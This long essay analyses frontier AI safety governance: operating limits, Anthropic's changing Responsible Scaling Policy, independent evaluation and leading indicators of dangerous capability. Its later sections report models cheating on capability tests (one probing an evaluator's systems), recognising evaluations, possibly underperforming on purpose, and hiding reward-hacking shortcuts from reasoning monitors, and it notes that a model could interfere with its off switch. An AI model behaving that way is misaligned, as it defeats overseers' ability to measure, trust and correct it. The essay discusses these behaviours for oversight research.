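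The reactivity check also seems worth copying. Before testing a new model, the staff could write down the range of scores they expect on each dangerous-capability test. If a result fell outside the range, they would have a week to re-examine the safety case and could not widen access to the model in the meantime. The staff could use this check without knowing which score is dangerous, because a result outside the range would show that they had misjudged the model. Someone outside the team should approve the ranges, because the staff could otherwise choose ranges so wide, such as 0 to 100%, that no result could fall outside them.

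Known physics is much harder to replace. Engineers can calculate what pressure a steel vessel will withstand, but nobody can calculate how capable a model must be before people lose control of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain (2026), nevertheless builds on a proposal for such a limit. The SAFE AI Operating Point is an upper bound on capability and autonomy, beyond which humans could not keep effective control. In its simplest form the rule is

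C ≤ C_max

where C is a system's capability and C_max is the most that anyone should build or deploy. Toh and Jain add a second limit, on how widely a developer may offer a system. Permitted access shrinks as capability, autonomy and the possible consequences grow, and reaches zero at C_max.

In nuclear terms, C_max is a safety limit. But the paper gives no value for it and no scale for measuring C, and it doesn't specify what staff should do, or how quickly, when a safeguard fails. I think developers should start with the outer layers, because they can test whether a monitor works without knowing the value of C_max. Such limits would keep a developer's safeguards in the condition that its safety case assumes. They would not show whether the safety case was right, and at Davis-Besse even engineers who understood the chemistry relied on a limit that didn't reveal the danger.

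AI also lacks a regulator that licenses each model, stations inspectors at the company and decides when a model may restart after a shutdown. Governments could create one, although the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had such a regulator and still came close to disaster. In California, a developer could make its operating limits partly enforceable now by including them in its published safety framework, but the penalties in SB 53 also give it a reason to leave them out.

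A safe shutdown state is in some ways easier to achieve for AI than for a reactor. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers in minutes, while a reactor takes many hours to cool down and needs further cooling after that. But a hospital may depend on the model by the time it is shut down, and an AI agent that stops halfway through changing a bank's records could leave them in disorder. The US rules for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel may be a better guide than the rules for reactors. When such a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator can shut down only the affected part, and should not do even that if it would reduce the margin of safety. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked but kept the model available for other uses.

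Shutdown also works only if the system stops when told to. Unlike a reactor, a model acting against its developer might interfere with the monitor or the off switch, so both should run on systems that the model cannot reach. Published weights have no shutdown state, because the developer cannot recall them. The developer would have to meet every condition before publishing them, since it could not carry out any of the required actions afterwards.

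## If-then commitments

Operating limits tell staff what to do when an existing safeguard breaks. But a new model may also gain a dangerous ability before anyone has built the safeguards it needs. Developers have tried to prepare for this with if-then commitments, which take the following form:

If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay training or release until they are.

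For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company will not offer the model to the public until it can reliably block such requests. The "if" is a capability threshold, and the "then" specifies the safeguard engineers need to build. The prospect of delay gives everyone else at the company a reason to help them.

### From METR's proposal to company policy

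METR published the idea in 2023 under the name of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September of that year. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, set out its general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have published similar frameworks since Anthropic did, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Only nine of the 12 policies that METR reviewed in 2025 had capability thresholds, so at most nine could contain a complete if-then commitment.

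Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that the policy's original aims were to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create more agreement about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

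METR's proposal also included an escape clause that would let a developer set its promise aside. If a cautious company believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, "in some scenarios they may continue scaling themselves". The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

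According to Williams and Freund, a clause in Anthropic's first policy covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to any rival that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while making a case to the US government for regulation. The clause, which appeared only in a footnote, now covered ordinary competition as well as emergencies.

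### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer implies that it would.

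| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would delay training and release | No general promise to delay |
| Existing safeguards against biological misuse | Required | Anthropic still commits to maintain them |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Expected at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
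| Plans for future safeguards | Attached to each threshold | Public, non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Published assessment | Mostly about one model or set of safeguards | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |

The third row explains much of the change. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it enough to have a similar effect. The company therefore separated what it planned to do alone from what it thought every developer should do.

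The Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The work is useful, and the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

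Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some it uses only internally. It must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk and describe any noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from those in the previous report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors, must both approve.

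Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about loss of control as eight claims, one of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists ways the argument could fail and includes a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

That report also disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. A company that only wanted to look good would have been tempted to leave this out, so the reports do seem informative. But outsiders learned of the filter gap only when Anthropic told them.

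### When three developers promise to stop

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. It commits Anthropic to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving models that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second case, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then have to match their overall level of protection before continuing.

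Both conditions depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic may not be able to find out. If Anthropic had five such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of having a strong safety argument, the chance that all five had one would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

| Policy | When the developer promises to stop | How it allows for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards do not keep risk acceptable | A footnote lets it lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
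| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safety measures that it does not match | The promise applies only in these two situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" level before the company has specified adequate safeguards | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No release of a model above a threshold until an internal body approves the safety case | It describes some measures as recommendations for the industry collectively |

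On paper, OpenAI makes the firmest promise to stop development, because its framework requires a halt at the critical level. The promise is less clear when the company doesn't know whether a model has reached that level, as happened with one model's cyber abilities in August 2026. Google DeepMind's wording, like Anthropic's new approach, distinguishes what one company will do from what would make the whole industry safe.

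### Pressure to find that a threshold has not been crossed

Karnofsky's first argument for the change concerns honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its old policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

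A simple model shows how such pressure can move a boundary. Suppose a company thinks only about its own costs, and will lose $2 billion if it denies crossing a threshold and turns out to be wrong. Declaring a crossing makes sense to the company only if

probability of having crossed > cost of declaring ÷ cost of a wrong denial

If the required safeguards cost $100 million, the company will declare that it has crossed the threshold once it thinks the chance that it has is more than 5%. If they cost $1 billion, it will wait until the chance exceeds 50%. If crossing requires a pause that costs more than $2 billion, the company will never declare that it has crossed, even when it is certain. The published threshold has the same wording in all three cases.

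Real executives also care about safety and their reputations, so they won't follow this formula exactly. But when evidence is ambiguous, they can move partway towards it without lying. Anthropic's judgements about its newest models were already close, so a small bias could have changed the result.

Events in November provide a rough test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

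According to Karnofsky, that decision would have led to a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and submit its reports to outside review. These duties are substantial but leave the company free to continue. Anthropic made declaring a crossing less burdensome in February and declared one in November, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument.

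There are other explanations. The models had improved greatly in those nine months, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by July. American law also punishes companies that mislead investors in a prospectus, so wrongly denying a crossing had become riskier. And some investors may welcome the news that a company's AI is about to speed up its own research. If so, the pressure may now favour declaring a crossing.

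Critics can accept that the pressure existed and still object to removing the commitment to pause. If a company can't judge its models fairly when a pause depends on the answer, that is a reason to have someone else judge them. Removing the commitment makes it easier for the company to answer honestly, but it also makes the answer less important. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry less than some critics do because they already doubted that the company would pause.

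Karnofsky also credits the old policy's incentives with making Anthropic's filters much harder to get around than they would otherwise have been. This took work from many departments with different priorities, including those that ran the production systems, handled customers' complaints about blocked questions, and worked with other companies that offer the models. He concludes that a demanding target works well if people can reach it, but distorts their judgement if they can't. Staff preparing for the higher thresholds felt they could only try ideas that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline was far away.

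### What a lone pause can achieve

Anthropic's second argument is that a pause by one company may achieve little, or even make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it loses influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. The least careful developers then set the pace. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

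This is a good argument against an unconditional pause, but the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong requirements that it could relax because of competitors. It now starts with weaker ones, and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The new policy therefore favours going ahead when nobody knows what rivals are doing, whereas the old one favoured waiting.

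Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real, but argue that by Anthropic's own logic, it should push harder for regulation, since only a common rule would solve the problem. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices lead others to copy them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this admission that if Anthropic could still influence others from second place, it would lose less by slowing down than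 its argument suggests. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so persuading others to copy them would not justify speeding up the race.

Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training. Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development altogether.

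The announced reason was to let safety and security measures keep pace with development. That is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it isn't one of the two situations in which version 3.4 requires a delay. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. When it withheld a model from general release on another occasion, it also said its policy had not required this, according to a comment quoted in *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*.

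These decisions weaken the claim that a company under commercial pressure will never hold back alone, though it is too early to know whether the November pause will influence rivals. They also show a weakness of relying on the chief executive's judgement, even if that judgement is wise. Rasmussen wanted people to see the boundary while they were approaching it. If the company's most important decisions to hold back don't follow from its published thresholds, its engineers and competitors can't use those thresholds to predict when it will stop.

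### Whether a pause would look like a false alarm

Karnofsky's third argument is about the grey zone, in which Anthropic can't show either that risks are low or that they are high. He expects this period to last a long time. If Anthropic paused during it, he thinks governments and the public would mostly see the pause as crying wolf, and might pay less attention to a later warning backed by better evidence.

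He made a similar point about the escape clause. Some people hoped that if Anthropic ever used it, the announcement that AI development was no longer safe would alarm governments into acting. He expected nobody to act, and other developers to learn that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a more convincing signal than a report. Any company can write that its technology is dangerous, and cynics may take this as advertising. A company that gives up months of revenue is harder to dismiss. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report will get the same reaction as a pause if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable and then defends releasing the model.

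An uncertain danger can also justify stopping even if stopping persuades nobody. A pilot who lands early because of a fuel warning has acted sensibly even if the gauge turns out to be faulty. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest against pausing to raise the alarm, and applies less to pausing to finish a safeguard before releasing a model.

A pause might also look less like a false alarm if the company published the reason for it in advance. If a developer announces in January that it will wait 60 days whenever a model passes a certain test, and a model passes in June, it can present the delay as routine. If it stops suddenly without having published a trigger, people may look for other motives, such as a shortage of computing power.

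### A promise the company can change

The angriest critics objected mainly to what the change revealed about the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a company has not committed to pause if it can change the commitment when the time comes. He said Anthropic staff had repeatedly told him the policy did bind the company. In his view, a pause really depended on whether the company's leaders thought it was a good idea.

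Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always described the policy as something it would revise, but accepts that the company gave people the impression of a binding promise. He takes significant responsibility for the change, and argues that fixed promises can be harmful in a field that changes this fast, because a company may find it has bound itself to an expensive measure that does little for safety. Williams and Freund share some of the critics' doubts but think it is better to be honest about these limits than to leave in place a promise that the company won't keep.

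Habryka's objection is strong, but it doesn't show that a revisable promise is worthless. People plan around laws even though legislatures can repeal them, partly because repeal takes time and happens in public. Anthropic's board has to approve each change to the company's policy after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a record of the changes. But version 3.4 allows the company to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect, so in principle staff could learn on the same day that a model had crossed a limit and that the limit no longer applied.

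A waiting period would fix much of this. If changes that weaken a commitment took effect only after six months, the old limit would apply to any model that was nearly ready for release. The company could still correct mistakes, and could make a rule stricter immediately. The waiting period might need an exception for emergencies, but someone outside the company should have to approve each use of it.

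California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through separate compliance documents. A promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore have no legal force.

### Separating the measurer from the payer

Attaching a consequence to a boundary makes people pay attention to it, as with Anthropic's filters, but also gives them a reason to misjudge how close they are to it. That incentive grows with the size of the consequence and the uncertainty of the measurement. A large automatic penalty may work well if anyone can check the result, as with a limit on computing power, but it works badly for a threshold that depends on a company's own opinion of its models.

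One way to reduce the distortion is to divide a large consequence into smaller steps. In the earlier example, where wrongly denying a crossing would cost the company $2 billion, it would declare a crossing at a 5% chance if declaring led only to $100 million of extra testing. It would wait for a 50% chance if it had to spend $1 billion at once. Another way is to punish false or careless reporting instead of the crossing itself. If the cost of a wrong denial rose from $2 billion to $20 billion, the company would declare at 5% even if it then had to spend $1 billion.

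The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to do the measuring. Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report both covers a model above the threshold for automated research and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model is above the threshold. The condition on omissions is met if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust thinks it is. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

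Researchers in other fields have tested whether independence improves measurement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

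A government could copy much of this for AI by charging every frontier developer a levy and using the money to pay evaluators it selects. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations can do the work. Under Anthropic's policy, the company selects its own reviewers with the Trust's approval. The reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies.

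Independent evaluators also need access to developers' private data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that it saw extensive private data but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this because the information could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

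Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Amodei writes that this work has begun. Their presence should make it harder to hide that the boundary has been crossed, but the evaluators may come to share the assumptions of the staff they work beside every day. They would also depend on the company's continued cooperation unless the law guaranteed their access.

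Even a perfectly independent evaluator would sometimes find the evidence ambiguous. Independence removes a reason to interpret doubt in the company's favour, but somebody still has to decide in advance what happens when there is doubt. The evaluator also has no say over the release. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to release a model, and they can go ahead even after an unfavourable review.

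A regulator could begin by attaching a small automatic consequence to the evaluator's finding. If the evaluator could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer would have to publish a reply to the evaluator's concerns and wait 30 days before widening access. A 30-day delay would be a small enough burden for a company to accept without much resistance. Halting development for a year would be a far greater burden, and would need an authority that could impose the same halt on the company's rivals.

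## Leading indicators

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only when a model crosses a threshold has no time left to build safeguards. It needs leading indicators, which are measurements that change early enough for someone to act before the company reaches the boundary. Lagging indicators count harm or failure that has already happened, such as deaths, injuries or successful attacks.

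The same measurement can be both a lagging and a leading indicator. For example, the number of days on which a misuse filter failed is a lagging indicator of how well engineers maintain the filter and a leading indicator of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

A useful leading indicator changes well before an accident, tracks the hazard that worries the company, and is hard to improve without making anything safer. Few measurements do well on all three. A company's safety budget may shrink years before an accident, but it is a poor guide to whether the filters work, and managers can raise it by relabelling staff. A count of attacks that got past the filters tracks the hazard closely, but it rises only after attacks have succeeded.

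### The refinery with good injury figures

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. For about three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

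The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average, although three workers had died there in separate accidents. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and concluded that BP's reliance on this rate had hidden the true state of process safety, the practice of keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reached a similar conclusion about all of BP's American refineries.

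Injury rates mostly count slips, cuts and falls, which have different causes from explosions. A campaign to make everyone hold the handrail will lower the injury rate but won't fix a faulty alarm. The injury figures were accurate, and they were hard to dismiss because they came from real accidents, but they didn't measure the risk of an explosion.

Better indicators were available. The Board found that the unit's vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the liquid had risen too high in the tower during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated these events. Each had ended without a disaster, so it looked like normal operation.

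The Board asked the industry to agree on better measurements, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of indicators, from the most lagging (Tier 1) to the most leading (Tier 4). The last column of the table illustrates how an AI company might adapt them.

| Tier | In a refinery | Possible equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of dangerous material with serious consequences, such as a death or a costly fire | Someone uses a model to cause serious harm |
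| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | An attacker gets dangerous instructions from a model, but no harm follows |
| 3 | The process goes outside its safe limits, or a safety device has to act | One filter misses a dangerous request and a second filter blocks it |
| 4 | Overdue inspections, unfinished training | Overdue filter tests, alerts that nobody has reviewed |

The lower tiers help partly because they supply more data. A refinery with one Tier 1 event every ten years could double its risk and see no clear change in its figures for many years. If it has 200 Tier 3 events a year, a rise to 300 is much too large to be chance. But the rise could also mean that staff have begun to report honestly, and a manager who punishes every increase will soon get fewer reports. Tier 4 figures are even easier to game, because someone can mark an inspection as complete without doing it properly.

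### What an AI company can watch

Tiers 3 and 4 work for AI safeguards much as they do for refinery equipment. But AI models become more dangerous from one year to the next, unlike a refinery's chemicals, so a developer also needs indicators of what its models can do.

SaferAI, which rates company frameworks, has proposed pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators. A risk indicator measures the source of danger, such as a model's score on laboratory problems, and a control indicator measures the safeguard, such as the share of test attacks that a filter blocks. By the time the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must have reached its own.

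Capability and safeguard scores are most informative when developers compare how quickly each is approaching its threshold. Suppose the filter must block 99% of test attacks by the time a model solves half the laboratory problems. Between spring and summer, the model's score rises from 35% to 48%, and the filter's rises from 97% to 97.5%. The company has not broken any limit, but at this pace the model will reach 50% within weeks, and the filter will need another nine months to reach 99%.

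Developers can also run early-warning tests with an alert level set below the capability threshold. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert level for cyberattacks without reaching the threshold. The company thought a revised model might reach the threshold within the next few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

An early warning should go off while risk is still low. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are compatible because METR called that threshold an early warning, so low risk is not a reason for a company to doubt the warning.

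METR's time horizon is probably the best-known indicator of general ability. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human specialists take to do them. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, and the model may finish it in minutes.

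This indicator changes early and allows comparison between generations of models. It tracks the hazard only loosely, since a model can have a long time horizon in programming and still give poor advice about growing a virus. It is more relevant to automated research and cyberattacks, which consist largely of long computer tasks. Even there, a model that succeeds half the time may be far too unreliable for a company but good enough for an attacker who can try again.

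Forecasts from scaling trends give the earliest warning because a developer can make them before training the full model. The developer trains several small models, measures how performance improves with computing power, and extends the curve. OpenAI used this method to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems.

These forecasts are less reliable for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right, a success rate of 80% per step gives about a 1% chance of finishing. At 90% per step the chance is 12%, and at 98% it is 67%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap in the final score. A company gets more warning by tracking the steps. On the simulated network attack, the average number of steps completed had already risen from 11 to 16 before any model finished.

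For automated research, Anthropic also asked its own staff about their use of models. METR (2026) reviewed this evidence in May and found that it provided little information about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and "more leading indicators of AI progress".

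METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. That absence is a lagging indicator. It was reassuring because people had been using the model for three months, but it would not help assess a model that the company was about to deploy.

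### How far below the threshold the alarm must sit

An early-warning level needs a safety margin, and its size depends on how fast models improve. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the alarm at one test and keeps improving until the next. The company then needs time to prepare its safeguards. If ability doubles at a steady rate,

alarm level = threshold ÷ 2^(warning time ÷ doubling time)

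where the warning time is the interval between tests plus the time needed to prepare.

Suppose a company wants new safeguards in place before a model reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of a specialist's work. If it tests every three months and needs six months to prepare, it needs nine months of warning. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, they grow about 4.3-fold in nine months (2.1 doublings), so the company must set its alarm at about 38 hours, or 23% of the threshold.

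METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025. Progress may have sped up since January, so the table includes a two-month doubling time as a stress test.

| Doubling time | Alarm level if no preparation is needed | Alarm level with six months to prepare | The same, if the true horizon may be twice the measured one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 119 hours | 66 hours | 33 hours |
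| 4.3 months | 99 hours | 38 hours | 19 hours |
| 2 months | 57 hours | 7 hours | 4 hours |

A twofold allowance for error is modest. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, but the 95% confidence interval was 6 to 98 hours, with the upper end almost seven times the estimate.

By this calculation, the alarm for a one-month threshold should probably have gone off already. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. Models tend to do best on well-specified tasks like these, so the same agents may have a shorter horizon on messier work.

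Preparation time can have the largest effect on the result. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights against state-backed thieves might require a pause of years. If preparation takes two years, the same formula puts the alarm at about two hours, which the best models passed in 2025. An alarm based on current ability is of little use for a safeguard that takes this long to build, so the company has to start work from a forecast.

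Shortening preparation by a month helps as much as shortening the gap between tests by a month. If the company built most of the safeguard in advance and needed only three months to finish it, it could set the alarm at 61 hours instead of 38. The alarm would go off less often for models that turn out to be far from the threshold, so staff would be more likely to take it seriously.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas companies release models in steps. On the simulated attack, Opus 4.6, released in February, finished none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released in April, finished three of ten in its first evaluation and six of ten in a later one. A developer can make the steps smaller by testing partly trained versions. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing whenever the effective scale of training had grown sixfold and after every three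 months of further tuning. Dangerous ability could still grow more than expected between tests, since nobody knows exactly how much a sixfold increase adds.

### Readings that are too high or too low

If an indicator understates a model's ability, the warning comes too late. This is worse than a warning that comes too early because the indicator overstates ability, although early warnings cost money and may eventually teach people to ignore them.

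A model can score too high if it saw the answers in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 tasks, about 34% of the collection behind METR's benchmark, have public solutions that almost certainly ended up in training data. The benchmark it examined used 97 tasks, and it is unclear how many of the 64 were among them. If newer models have memorised more solutions, part of the measured growth isn't real.

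Models also cheat on capability tests. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect this, and they treat its count as a lower bound because it probably misses some cases. In one cyber test that they had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model kept trying to cheat until it attempted to reach the institute's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but in a refinery this would be a Tier 3 event. Removing the cheating from a score makes it a better measure of ability, and the cheating is worth recording as a separate indicator.

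Saturated tests are a common reason for scores that are too low. The best models solve nearly everything in these tests, so the scores can't reflect further progress. The level gauge at Texas City had the same defect. It covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and shortly before the explosion it showed less than nine feet and falling, while the liquid was at about 158 feet. When METR published the wide interval for Opus 4.6, it warned that its task set was close to saturation. Anthropic's quick biology tests were in a similar state by February.

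A company should retire a test before scores reach the maximum, and have a harder one ready. Harder tests are expensive to build because METR has to pay specialists to do each task to learn how long it takes. At a horizon of 160 hours, a single human attempt costs a month's salary.

Better prompting or more computing power can also reveal abilities that the first test missed. This happens after release too, as customers connect a model to new tools and discover better ways to instruct it. In 2023 Tom Davidson and several co-authors surveyed such improvements, none of which required expensive retraining. They estimated that most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The safety margin should allow for the improvements that outsiders will make between tests.

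### Models that recognise a test

Any measurement of behaviour is doubtful if the subject can tell it is being measured. In 96% of the episodes in AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

The rate at which a model raises the possibility that it is being tested is easy to misread, because the model may not have concluded that it is, and may behave the same way whatever it concludes. Evaluators need to know how often the suspicion changes the model's behavior.

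Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's recognition that it is being tested influences its choices. In each of many test conversations, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity looked for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. A judge then scored the result from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the recognition had influenced a real choice. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

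The 43% is more worrying than the 96%, although it comes from different tests. But even the 43% doesn't show how the model's choices changed. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or refused a harmless request because it suspected a trap. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test conversations. If it recognises the test and changes its behaviour in 43% of them, and never misbehaves in those, then its rate of misbehaviour in the other 57% is about 1.8%. This correction is small, but the true rate could be much higher if the conversations with the strongest temptation to misbehave are also the easiest to recognise as tests. In that case, no simple adjustment will recover the true rate.

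In March, METR (2026) had already made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Test recognition is also a problem for ability tests if a model deliberately does badly on them. The biology assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers recognition and deliberate underperformance in a single section.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of actual use. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, since a difference would be a warning. Both approaches get harder as models improve. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, which test whether it behaves as intended, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught it to game them.

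### A penalty that damaged the indicator

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is potentially an excellent leading indicator because it shows a plan before the model carries it out, but it works only while it reflects what the model is going to do.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had unintentionally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means satisfying the scoring system without doing the task properly. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%.

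The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, although anyone watching only the written reasoning would have seen a great improvement. According to details from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with shortcuts, and features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

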